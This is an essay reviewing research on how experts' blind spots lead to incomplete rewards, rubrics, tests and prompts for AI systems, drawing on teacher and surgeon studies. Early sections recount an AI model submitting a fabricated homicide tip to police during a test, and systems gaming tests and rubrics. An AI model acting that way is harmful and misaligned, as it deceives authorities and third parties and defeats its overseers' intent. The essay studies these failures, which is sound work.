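# Expert blind spots as a source of misspecified rewards, rubrics and prompts

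## What is the claim, and what would it predict?

People who know a subject well tend to leave out things that a less knowledgeable person needs to hear, because they no longer notice that they know them. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot. Somebody also has to write down what an AI system should do, whether as a scoring rule, grading criteria, tests or an instruction in ordinary English, and the system acts on what that person wrote. The claim is that what experts take for granted predicts where the texts they write for AI systems will fail.

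An incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the claim. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", in Anthropic's words as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent in a tip through the police form there. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and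 never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action.

Nobody hiring a temp to try out websites would think to tell them not to invent evidence in a murder case, because the temp would already know not to. But the example is ambiguous. Whoever wrote the instructions may have thought the rule too obvious to state, or may never have imagined a police form. A careful reader could also have inferred the rule from the ban on destructive submissions, so the failure was partly the model's.

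### What people write for AI systems

Here, a specification is whatever a person writes to tell an AI system what they want from it. DeepMind (2020) uses "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment, but the narrower sense fits better here because the claim is about what people leave out when they write specifications.

One kind of specification is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to what a system does. Training then tries to raise that number by changing the system's policy, the rule it follows to choose an action in each situation. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Chess is easy because the player knows exactly what they want and can write it down in a line. Van Roy points out that when there are millions of possible situations,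 or infinitely many, specifying a reward for each would take more time and thought than anyone has.

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. A second model, the verifier, decides during training whether an answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual arithmetic. Criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should contain (presence-based criteria), and criteria with negative weights describe faults (absence-based criteria). The reward is

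(weights of wanted features present + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights).

An invented rubric for travel advice gives 5 points for a daily itinerary, 3 for a cost estimate and −2 for a false statement. An answer that avoids false statements is credited with those 2 points, so the maximum is 10. An answer with an itinerary, no costs and one false statement earns 5/10, and removing the false statement raises it to 7/10. If the rubric's author travels constantly, they might forget to include visas, which are a conditional requirement, meaning one that applies only in certain situations, since a domestic trip needs no visa. Omitting the visa criterion has the same effect on the score as giving it zero weight, so an answer that sends somebody abroad without the right papers can still score a perfect 1.

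A test suite is a set of automatic checks that a program has to pass. A prompt is text that a user gives a finished model, like the instructions in the Philadelphia case. The model usually isn't trained against the prompt, and it interprets the prompt using what it has already learned, which ought to help it fill gaps.

Misspecification means that a system can satisfy a specification without doing what the specification's author wants. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines this formally for reward functions. The author has expectations about which situations the robot should reach or avoid, and a picture of how the robot and its surroundings work. They settle on a reward when, according to that picture, every policy they imagine the robot choosing would meet all the expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that earns the maximum reward in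 the robot's actual surroundings violates at least one expectation. A reward can therefore be misspecified before anything has gone wrong.

Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking when a system satisfies the letter of a specification but misses its purpose. A well-known example involves GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by mutating the code and keeping the variants that pass more tests. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recounts that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A human coder would know without being told that the output should contain the original items, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, attributes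 the problem to tests "written with human coders in mind".

### Three things that go by one name

"Expert blind spot" covers at least three mechanisms that would damage a specification in different ways. *Expert Blind Spot*, by Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, touches on all of them but doesn't clearly separate them.

The deepest cause of expert blind spots is automated knowledge, meaning skill practised until it runs without attention. Novices work through a task deliberately, so they can remember and report the steps. Experts who think aloud in their own field have less memory of the steps to draw on. They leave things out because they cannot easily put them into words, and asking "have you forgotten anything?" probably wouldn't help much.

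Experts also leave out things they could easily say, because they assume everyone knows them. The general tendency to overestimate how much others share one's knowledge is called the curse of knowledge. Nathan and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Pamela Grossman of six English teachers, all of whom knew literature and grammar well but only three of whom had trained as teachers. When planning for an imaginary ninth-grade class, the untrained three took 72% of their readings from the literary canon, while the trained three took 78% from books for adolescents. Grossman reports that the untrained teachers expected their students to know and care as much as they remembered doing themselves. Six teachers are too few to measure the effect. But both groups knew the subject and differed in their training about students, which suggests that expertise does harm mainly when nothing offsets it.

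Experts can also go wrong without leaving anything out, by ordering a subject according to its formal structure. Nathan and Koedinger asked 105 teachers to rank mathematics problems by how hard students would find them. Students with a year of algebra behind them solved fewer than 30% of the problems written as equations and more than half of those written in words. The 39 high-school teachers in the sample expected the reverse, reasoning that equations are "pure math" and stories need translating first. The rank correlation between their predictions and students' actual performance was 0, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, it was 0.73. They also taught younger children, so their lighter mathematical training may not be the whole explanation. If experts ordered a rubric in the same way, they would weight its criteria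 wrongly without omitting any, so counting missing criteria would not reveal the error.

### Failures with other causes

Many specifications fail for reasons unrelated to what an expert left unsaid, so a fair test of the claim must exclude those cases.

Sometimes nobody knew the relevant fact. Weimer describes a run in which GenProg "repaired" a program by making it crash every time. Two pieces of test software interpreted an error code differently, and together they recorded the crash as a pass. Interviewing the test authors beforehand would not have revealed this. In a milder version, the author is mistaken. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, and a supervisor who has them the wrong way round. Any reward the supervisor would accept as correct then sends the robot to the wrong state, and more detail from the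 supervisor would not help. A false belief can also cause an omission, since an author who wrongly believes that a robot cannot jump onto a table will not bother to forbid it.

In other cases the author states the goal but measures it badly. In one story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an experimenter who wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. The experimenter then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

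Finally, authors sometimes knowingly choose a poor stand-in. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible verifiers with a panel of three stronger models. A cheap verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while a much more expensive one agreed on 92% of both. They cite price as one reason weak verifiers remain common. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) lists more reasons for incomplete rewards, drawn from the economics of contracts: limited foresight, the cost of design, things that nobody can implement, and plans to revise the reward later or let somebody else complete it. A blind spot could explain some of the limited foresight, but not a decision to save money.

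Real cases are hard to sort into these categories. Physicists once supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms so that an evolutionary program could search for low-energy structures, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the program had violated the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the physics model had missed that case. This could be called an omission, since every physicist knows that atoms do not share a location, or a bad measurement of energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* warns that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they have seen it. This hindsight favors calling the error an omission, because almost any missing requirement looks too obvious to mention after a system has violated it. Before blaming a blind spot, one would want some sign that the author had the knowledge at the time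 and would have stated it if asked.

### Five predictions

If blind spots are a real source of misspecification, and not just a label that people attach afterwards, the following should hold.

1. Omissions fall mostly on decisions and conditions, less on actions. An action is visible even to the person performing it. The judgement about when to perform it, or when to stop, is what practice makes automatic, and surgeons who talk through their own operations are a natural place to look for the difference. In a specification, conditional requirements should go missing more often than requirements that always apply.

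2. Omissions fall on prohibitions that no competent person would break. The standard illustration, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), is a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes and so ignores a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms reads in an implied duty not to smash it. In another of the evolution anecdotes, a program designed an optical system that met every formal requirement and contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. This prediction is weaker support than it seems, because prohibitions are endless, and an author with no blind spot at all would still fail to list most of them.

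3. Omissions grow with the author's expertise. This needs careful wording. A novice cannot leave out what they never knew, but their rubric will lack it all the same, so a count of gaps in the finished text would flatter the expert. The prediction has to concern the share of the author's own knowledge that fails to reach the page. An expert could do worse on that measure and still write the better specification.

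4. Structured questioning or a test reader recovers what is missing. The most developed form of questioning is cognitive task analysis, a kind of interview that draws out the steps and decisions an expert does not mention unprompted. Weimer's advice to people who write tests is a homemade relative of it: ask whether an empty program could pass, or one that always crashes. The first question would have exposed the hole in the sorting tests. Mechergui and Sreedharan automate the idea with a robot that works out which states its user might care about and asks about the doubtful ones. In small grid worlds it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average to avoid breaking any expectation. But the "user" in these trials was a table of correct answers. Whether a person could have produced them is exactly what automated knowledge puts in doubt.

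5. Under optimisation, quality falls on the omitted items. This is the boldest of the five, since it says that training makes the unmentioned things worse, when they might simply stay as they were. For that to happen, whatever earns points has to compete with whatever the author left out, as when longer answers meet more criteria and also contain more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues do report factual correctness and conciseness declining while rubric scores rose. Against that, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in training, notes that reversed rubrics ruin a model's scores but that incomplete ones "degrade gracefully".

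The claim connects research in education and AI that has mostly developed separately. Education researchers have measured what experts fail to tell students. AI researchers have collected ways that systems exploit gaps in specifications, usually with little interest in why the author left them. Even the comparison with incomplete contracts, which *Learning from Learning Machines* credits to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, "remain[s] underexplored" for language models, according to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). Some people do assert the link. For example, Grawitch argues in *When the Goblins Take Over* that much human judgement rests on tacit knowledge that people struggle to turn into instructions for an AI system, but this is an opinion essay and tests nothing. A direct test would have experts and less experienced people write specifications for the same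 task, interview them afterwards to find out what they knew but left out, train systems on each version, and check whether the failures involve the omitted items. Such tests are scarce, and most of the available evidence covers either what people leave out or how systems exploit the gaps, but not both.

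## How much do experts leave out when they teach?

Education researchers have studied expert blind spots in two ways. Some asked mathematics teachers which problems students would find hard and compared their predictions with students' results. Others recorded surgeons explaining an operation and counted what they left out. The mathematics studies came first, but only the surgery studies directly measure how much experts omit.

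### Teachers who expected equations to be easy

In the 1950s, American academics redesigned school mathematics in a programme known as the New Math. They based it on set theory and number theory because universities organised the subject that way. Nathan and colleagues treat its failure as a case of expert blind spot, because the mathematicians expected children who saw the logical structure to come to understand the rest, as university students did. Critics also complained that nobody had prepared the teachers, so the episode illustrates expert blind spot but does not prove it.

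*An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) tested for the same mistake on a small scale by having 105 teachers rank six types of problem by difficulty. Three types were arithmetic, with the result unknown, and three were algebra, with a starting quantity unknown. Each set of three had an equation, the same equation put into words, and a story. A later version of the task included the equation D × 4 + 25 = 68.36. A matching story might describe four equal payments and a $25 fee that total $68.36. A student who has never mastered equations can solve the story problem by subtracting the fee and dividing the rest by four. The equation needs the same arithmetic, but the student has to understand the notation first.

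Nathan and Koedinger use the term "symbol-precedence view" for the teachers' usual expectation that students learn arithmetic before algebra and can solve equations before word problems. High-school teachers held this view most often. Six types of problem make 15 pairs. The rank correlation between teachers' predictions and students' results is roughly the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by 15. The middle-school teachers' correlation of 0.73 therefore means they got about 13 pairs right and 2 wrong, while the high-school teachers' correlation of 0 means they got as many wrong as right. The difference is big, but a few pairs account for all of it, because each reversed pair shifts the correlation by 0.13.

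The rankings are evidence that experts get the order wrong, not that they leave things out. *Rethinking Formalisms in Formal Education* (Nathan, 2005) describes the belief behind the equations-first order, that learners need to understand a subject's abstract principles before they can apply them.

But Nathan and Koedinger suggest that teachers might also have picked up the order from algebra textbooks, which commonly put equations first. A teacher who has used the same book for ten years could rank equations as easiest out of habit, however much mathematics they know. Nathan and Koedinger also found that teachers' agreement with reform-minded statements about learning did not match their decisions about instruction.

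Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, excluded the effect of teaching experience by testing 48 trainee secondary-school teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to see equations as a prerequisite for story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach. So the difference between high-school and middle-school teachers probably doesn't come only from the age of their students. Two problems remain. All 48 had presumably learned from the same kind of textbook when they were students. And the trainees who had taken more mathematics courses had taken fewer courses on how to teach it, so the ranking could reflect what they hadn't studied.

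Lo (2006) repeated the ranking task with 40 trainee teachers in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge* and found a similar result. Lo gave them a ten-question algebra test worth 40 points and split them at the median score of 29. By Lo's criterion, 18 of the 20 higher scorers ranked the problems in the equations-first order, compared with 11 of the 20 lower scorers. If algebra scores made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred studies. The average correlation with the equations-first order was 0.86 for the higher scorers' rankings and 0.42 for the lower scorers', compared with 0.72 and 0.48 in Nathan and Petrosino's sample.

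The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Lo dropped two outliers from the higher-scoring group before calculating the 0.86. The dissertation's "95% confidence intervals" for the two groups are also miscalculated, since they extend exactly one reported standard deviation either side of the average. More than half of the 11 lower scorers, who knew less algebra, also expected equations to come first, so the expectation is widespread, and knowing more mathematics seems to strengthen it rather than create it. That is roughly what one would see if people learned the idea from textbooks and expertise made it harder to doubt.

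Lo also interviewed eight of the trainees, and the interviews complicate the result. Cheryl, who scored 95% on the test, planned to teach seventh-graders the equation above, then harder equations, and only then story problems, as an application. She had several ways of presenting what she knew but did not begin by finding out what the students knew. Trevor, who scored 90%, was the only one of the eleven strongest scorers who did not put equations first. Jennifer, who scored 60%, did not put them first either. She also thought that mathematics teachers need no more mathematics than their students, because they can learn it from the textbook. Her ranking was better than Cheryl's, but few schools would want teachers with her weaker grasp of mathematics.

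In all of these studies, it is hard to tell whether knowing mathematics or lacking experience with students causes the blind spot. Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, come closer to separating the two. They compared 34 trainees with 13 working teachers who had taught for almost 13 years on average. Both groups got about three-quarters of ten timed ninth-grade tasks right, so they were about equally good at the mathematics. After each task, they estimated how many students in an imaginary class of 30 would solve it. Half the tasks had an ordinary format, and the other half were designed to help beginners, with features such as a worked example or a diagram with the angles marked where the student needs them.

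| | Students who solved the task | Trainees' error | Working teachers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 44% | +16 points | +6 points |
| Version designed for beginners | 51% | +7 points | −1 point |

Only the trainees' errors were statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was not, and 13 teachers are too few to show whether experience cures the blind spot. The evidence is firmer that, in both groups, people's estimates followed how hard they had found the task themselves much more closely than they followed students' results. They used themselves as a stand-in for the student, which is a measurable form of the curse of knowledge. The trainees found the beginners' versions slightly harder than the ordinary ones, although students did better on them. Anyone who edits a text by that feeling might cut the explanations that beginners need most.

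### Surgeons who tried to leave nothing out

A teacher who misjudges difficulty may still mention every step. To find out what experts leave out, researchers have to compare what the experts say with a list of what they could have said. They have done this mostly with surgeons.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor who watched. The department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to name anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the film with each surgeon, asking structured questions about their decisions (a cognitive task analysis). The researchers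 used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and the decisions involved, then scored the original teaching against both lists.

The surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When Sullivan and colleagues gave credit only for steps a surgeon had explained how to do, the scores fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. One step, for example, is to get rid of loops in the sigmoid colon, the bend just above the rectum. A beginner who hears only that knows what should happen but not how to do it. The scores for decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm, were 43%, 25% and 38%. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but the printed list has 16, and the percentages fit 7, 4 and 6 out of 16.

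A later study at the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), covered the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film. The researchers interviewed three others to build what they called a "gold standard" list of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. On average, the teaching surgeons left out 10 of the 14 items of knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained how to carry out only 3.6 of the 27 actions (13%).

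A learner was present in both studies, and the surgeons might have been sparing that person details. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, instead interviewed trauma surgeons one at a time about placing an emergency shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five with visual aids and surgical instruments available. Surgeons who described it without structured questioning still omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

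| Procedure | Surgeons | Actions not mentioned | Actions not explained | Decisions not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 | 39–54% | 50–74% | 57–75% |
| Emergency airway | 3 | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Artery shunt | 9 | – | – | nearly 70% |

If practice makes judgement automatic, experts should leave out decisions more often than actions. This was true of each colonoscopy surgeon, and on average in the airway operation. But experts left out explanations of how to perform an action about as often as decisions, and more often in the airway operation. They seem to say what they are doing but leave out how they do it and how they knew when to do it.

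Both gaps fit the idea of automated knowledge. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023), in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, explain that repeated practice links situations to actions through if–then rules, which fire faster the more often a person uses them. A surgeon who has felt the same resistance a thousand times eases off without noticing that the resistance is the reason. If so, experts should find it easier to report how they handle rare complications, because they still have to reason through them. None of the three surgical studies separates familiar decisions from unfamiliar ones, so this remains untested.

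Automation explains the missing clinical knowledge less well. Sullivan and colleagues distinguish knowledge of facts, which people hold consciously, from skill, which people use without awareness. If the 14 clinical items were mainly facts, the surgeons could have stated them. They may have assumed that trainee doctors already knew these facts, which would be the curse of knowledge. If that assumption was correct, leaving the facts out was sensible teaching.

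### How far to trust the counts

Later papers have generalized the 70% figure. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* gives it as the share of critical decisions that medical experts "typically" fail to describe. Frerejean and colleagues write that clinical experts who teach recall about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies. The three studies above do suggest roughly 70% for decisions, but they cover only 15 surgeons and three procedures, and the percentage for the airway operation is based on five decisions. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on both the colonoscopy and shunt studies.

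Experts also wrote the lists. The colonoscopy list came from the three surgeons whose teaching was marked against it, so each item was something at least one of them could state under questioning. But one surgeon's habit could become an essential step for all three, and the other two would then lose marks for not mentioning something they don't do. Borrowing the list from other surgeons, as was done for the airway operation, makes it more independent but makes this problem worse. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find no accepted standard for a colonoscopy and that different experts might have produced different results. They also had only one analyst, so nobody checked whether a second person would have drawn up the same list.

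Another weakness of the shunt comparison is that only one surgeon, chosen at random, had the structured interview. An eleventh surgeon approved the final protocol. Clark and colleagues report that the interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided description, a separate figure from the 70% share of missing decisions. If the protocol from that interview also served as the standard, the interview was partly judged against its own output.

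These flaws would mostly make omissions look more common than they are, but an expert-made list can also hide omissions. If every surgeon does a step without noticing and no question touches on it, the step never reaches the list and isn't counted as missing. These studies provide no good way to tell which error is larger.

Some omissions reflect the particular patient. The colonoscopy list includes removing polyps and choosing between a hot and a cold snare, the wire loop that cuts them off. A surgeon whose patient has no polyps has little reason to mention either. The researchers filmed each surgeon only once, and they concede that a harder case might have prompted surgeons to describe more. The omissions still matter to a beginner, whose next patient may have polyps. They also suggest that experts can leave out conditional requirements even when their knowledge isn't automated, because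 they describe the case in front of them or the typical case they have in mind.

The checklists also counted only what the surgeons said, although the junior doctors could see what was happening. A surgeon who says only "now we go round the bend" while working the scope round it has shown the beginner some of what the checklist records as missing, so the beginners probably learned more than the percentages suggest. The percentages are a better guide to what a written text would leave out, although a writer, unlike a surgeon in mid-procedure, has time to revise.

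The biggest limitation for the blind-spot claim is that nobody recorded a less expert surgeon doing the same thing. A doctor who had done only twenty colonoscopies might have left out even more, so the counts show that very skilled people leave out a great deal, but not that skill is the reason.

### Could the surgeons have said it?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made "tacit knowledge" a standard term, said that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a face in a crowd without being able to say how. Later researchers often use the term less strictly. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* describes tacit knowledge and intuition as practical know-how that can be explicit but often isn't, and concludes that drawing it out takes more than asking. An expert's text will have permanent gaps if the missing knowledge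 is tacit in the strict sense, but someone with better questions could fill them if it is tacit only in the looser sense.

The airway study suggests that the distraction of teaching explains little of what experts leave out. Across the study's three categories, the surgeons stated about 18 of the 46 items while teaching. When they simply described the operation at the start of the later interview, with nobody to teach, they stated 20 (44%), only about two more. Structured questions then raised the total to 31 (66%), so the surgeons were able to put those eleven additional items into words.

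The other 15 items, a third of the list, were still missing after questioning. Some may be tacit in Polanyi's sense. The questions may not have covered others, and some may be specific to how the three surgeons behind the list operate. Watching whether the teaching surgeons performed these steps would help distinguish these explanations, because a step that a surgeon always performs but cannot report under questioning is a good candidate for automated knowledge.

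Asking more people is another way to fill the gaps. Sullivan and colleagues settled on three surgeons because studies in other fields suggested that two to five experts are enough. Chao and Salvendy made this the subject of a 1994 paper on how the percentage of procedural knowledge acquired depends on the number of experts. A simple calculation shows why the answer bears on blind spots. Suppose that each expert mentions any given item with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others. Then *k* experts together mention a share of

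1 − 0.6^*k*

which is 40% for one expert, 78% for three and 92% for five. Now suppose instead that no expert ever mentions a quarter of the items, and that each mentions the rest a little more often, so that one expert alone still covers 40%. Three experts then reach only 67% and five reach 73%, and no number of experts gets past 75%. One expert's omission rate looks the same in both cases. Only the growth in coverage reveals whether experts forget different things, which a second author could supply, or share a blind spot. Even then, the full list has to come from somewhere other than what experts say, or the shared quarter will be missing from that too.

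Experts also differ in how much they leave out. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, a dissertation on building expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's reasoning), Chao tested 24 people on diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks. The expert's cognitive abilities significantly affected the percentage of knowledge that Chao could draw out. The colonoscopy surgeons worked in one department and had the same instructions, but the number of steps they explained ranged from 7 to 13 of the 26.

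## Can people who write instructions tell what their readers lack?

A junior doctor who misses something during an operation can ask about it or watch more closely. Someone following written instructions has only the page, so the writer has to anticipate what the reader won't know. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says it doesn't occur to writers to spell out steps that seem obvious to them, and he calls this curse "the chief contributor to opaque writing". Experiments support much of this, but they also show experts making the opposite mistake.

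### Guessing how a beginner will do

In 1999 Hinds asked experts to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, the task was learning to use voicemail on a mobile phone. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl report in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (2008) that the experts consistently underestimated how long the novices would take. Hinds called this the "curse of expertise" and suggested that experts struggle to imagine lacking their knowledge because it is so interconnected and comes to mind so easily.

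An expert who misjudges how long a task takes could still write down every step. But a 1992 experiment by Fussell and Krauss linked people's estimates of what others know to what they say. Speakers estimated how likely a partner was to know the names of various political celebrities, then described those celebrities so that the partner could identify them. How much they said about each one varied with that estimate. So someone who misjudges an audience will probably explain the wrong things.

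*Marketing Ideas* (Warren, Farmer and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2001 experiment in which Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer measured the harm to learners. Teachers explained to students how an electronic circuit works. Students whose teachers had advanced training in electronics made three times as many mistakes as students whose teachers had less, and took 50% longer. The better-trained teachers gave instructions such as "close the circuit", but students did better with "place the tip of the wire into the connector". The colonoscopy surgeons' explanations had similar gaps.

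People can overestimate what a learner understands even while teaching them. Wittwer and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Chi and colleagues asked tutors, during tutoring, to judge how well their students understood some biology. The tutors thought the students' understanding was more complete than it was.

### Describing a figure to someone who cannot see it

Experts differ from beginners in many ways besides what they know, but Traxler and Gernsbacher ran several experiments in which the writer's only advantage was knowing which picture was meant. In 1992 they had writers describe geometric figures, and readers used the descriptions to pick out each figure from a set of similar ones. Half the writers then learned how well their readers had done. According to *The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009), only the writers who got this feedback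 successfully revised their descriptions, and the benefit carried over when they described new figures.

The feedback showed the writers only how well their readers had done, not what to add. Once they knew something was wrong, they could evidently see the missing detail and put it into words. That fits the curse of knowledge better than automated knowledge, because a surgeon who can't report a step couldn't add it just from hearing that the student had failed.

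In 1993, instead of giving writers feedback, Traxler and Gernsbacher had half of them do the task their readers would later do, while the other half did an unrelated task. Again, only the first group improved their descriptions. Doing the readers' task had also shown these writers how other people described figures, but a further experiment showed that seeing those examples did not explain the improvement.

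Holliway and McCutchen then compared using a description with judging one. Schoolchildren described tangrams, figures made from a set of flat pieces, and each child received one sentence saying whether the description had worked. Before revising, one group rated three descriptions by other children and wrote a sentence of advice on each, while another tried to match three descriptions to the right figures. A third group revised without doing either. The children who did the matching revised best and also wrote the best descriptions of new figures. Rating, which resembles ordinary peer review, helped only the younger children, and only with the new figures. Children can rate a description as clear without testing it, but they soon notice a missing detail when they have to use the description to choose between four similar shapes.

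Sato and Matsushima (2006) tested whether writers get the same benefit from being told to think about their readers. Students described figures for others to draw. When asked to work out what information a reader would need, they took longer and wrote longer, more complex descriptions. But in another experiment, ninth-graders who were only told to keep an audience in mind wrote no better. They improved after seventh-graders read their texts and responded with drawings and comments, and they also did better on later tasks.

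None of this proves that feedback taught the writers how readers think. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* describes a game in which players chose clue words for a partner. They didn't improve over the rounds in one experiment, and in another they improved only because they discovered that rarer words make better clues. A writer of figure descriptions could likewise learn to add detail without understanding the reader any better. That habit would be good enough for the next set of figures, but it might not help with a different kind of reader.

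### Scholars describing their own research

Warren and colleagues tested whether people write less clearly about what they know best. Of the 688 marketing doctoral students they invited, 47 completed the study. Each student wrote one paragraph about their own main research project and another about a colleague's project that they knew but had not worked on. The students then rated how clear each paragraph would be to other marketing doctoral students. Two advanced doctoral students also rated the paragraphs, without knowing which ones described the writer's own project. A computer program scored them too, using how concrete and common the words were, the number of examples, and the share of sentences in the active voice.

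| | Own project | Colleague's project |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity according to the writer (1–7) | 5.47 | 4.93 |
| Clarity according to readers (1–7) | 4.24 | 4.51 |
| Clarity according to the program (average near 0) | −0.11 | 0.12 |

Writers overrated their clarity by 1.23 points for their own project and by 0.42 for a colleague's. People use a seven-point scale differently, so neither gap means much alone, but the 0.81-point increase between them is informative. Two-thirds of it comes from writers' greater confidence, which is statistically solid. The other third comes from readers' lower ratings, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, though the program did find a significant difference. The study therefore provides good evidence that knowledge makes writers more confident and weaker evidence that it makes their writing harder to understand.

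The program's score seems to measure something that matters to readers. In a separate study, marketing professors said they understood 82% of article openings that scored high and 68.5% of those that scored low. The score also partly measures small omissions. Warren and colleagues give the example "An exclusion manipulation was administered", which leaves out who did it and to whom. The writer knows both and may not notice that the reader doesn't.

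A weakness of this comparison is that the students chose which colleague's project to describe and may have picked one that was easy to summarise, while they had no choice about their own. In a follow-up that avoids this problem, Warren and colleagues taught half of a group of college-educated online workers about research on social exclusion and the other half about research on the credibility of advertisers. Everyone then proofread a report about social exclusion. The workers who had learned about that subject were less likely to realise that abstract, technical and passive sentences would confuse other readers. A short lesson was enough to make them worse at checking a report they had not written and had no pride in.

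### Experts who assume too little

Experts sometimes underestimate what their readers know. Bromme and colleagues (2001) asked experts and laypeople how widely known various computer terms were among laypeople. The experts gave more cautious estimates than the laypeople did, especially when the researchers had led them to think of their knowledge as exclusive. When most laypeople were thought to know a term, the experts clearly underestimated how many did. Alty and Coombs had described something similar in 1981 at computer help desks, where experts repeated or rephrased things without noticing that the customer already understood.

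Wittwer and colleagues tested how each mistake affects the learner. They paired 45 computer science students, the experts, with 45 laypeople who studied psychology or the humanities and had middling scores on a test of computer knowledge. The partners sat in separate rooms and exchanged typed messages. Each layperson sent the expert six prepared questions, such as why a printer would print only one part of a web page and how to fix it, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. The expert's screen showed a rating of the layperson's knowledge on a six-point scale. The rating was accurate for a third of the experts, two points too high for another third, and two points too low for the rest.

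The experts believed the ratings and adjusted their explanations to match. Before the conversation, the laypeople averaged about 1 point out of 18 on the six questions. Afterwards, those whose expert had a false rating had learned less than the others, whether the rating was too high or too low. This seems especially telling because the conversation lasted about an hour and a half and the laypeople could say they were lost or bored, which readers of a printed manual can't do.

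The researchers planted the false ratings, so the experiment can't show which mistake experts make more often on their own. But it suggests that experts don't always leave things out because they think everyone knows them. Laypeople whose knowledge the expert overestimated asked more questions about things they had failed to understand, while those whose knowledge the expert underestimated mainly asked for information missing from the explanation. An expert who expects too little of a reader may leave out the harder material, perhaps because including it seems pointless. A gap in a text could therefore come from either mistake, and finding out which would require asking the author.

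The right amount of explanation also depends on the reader. Wittwer and colleagues describe work by Britton and Gülgöz, who made a text much easier to understand by supplying background its author had left out. But other researchers found that students who already knew a fair amount learned more from the less coherent version of a text, apparently because they had to make the connections themselves. Writers therefore need to know their readers and cannot rely on a rule such as "keep it simple".

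### Starting from oneself

The usual explanation for why people overestimate what others know is that they start from their own knowledge and adjust too little for the other person. Nickerson set out this account in 1999, building on Tversky and Kahneman's work on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to its starting point. Nickerson's account fits the finding that mathematics teachers' estimates of how difficult tasks were followed how hard they had found the tasks themselves.

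A little algebra shows what the account implies. Suppose a writer corrects for a fraction *a* of the gap between their own knowledge and the reader's. Then

estimate = own knowledge − *a* × (own knowledge − reader's knowledge)

and the writer overestimates the reader by

(1 − *a*) × (own knowledge − reader's knowledge).

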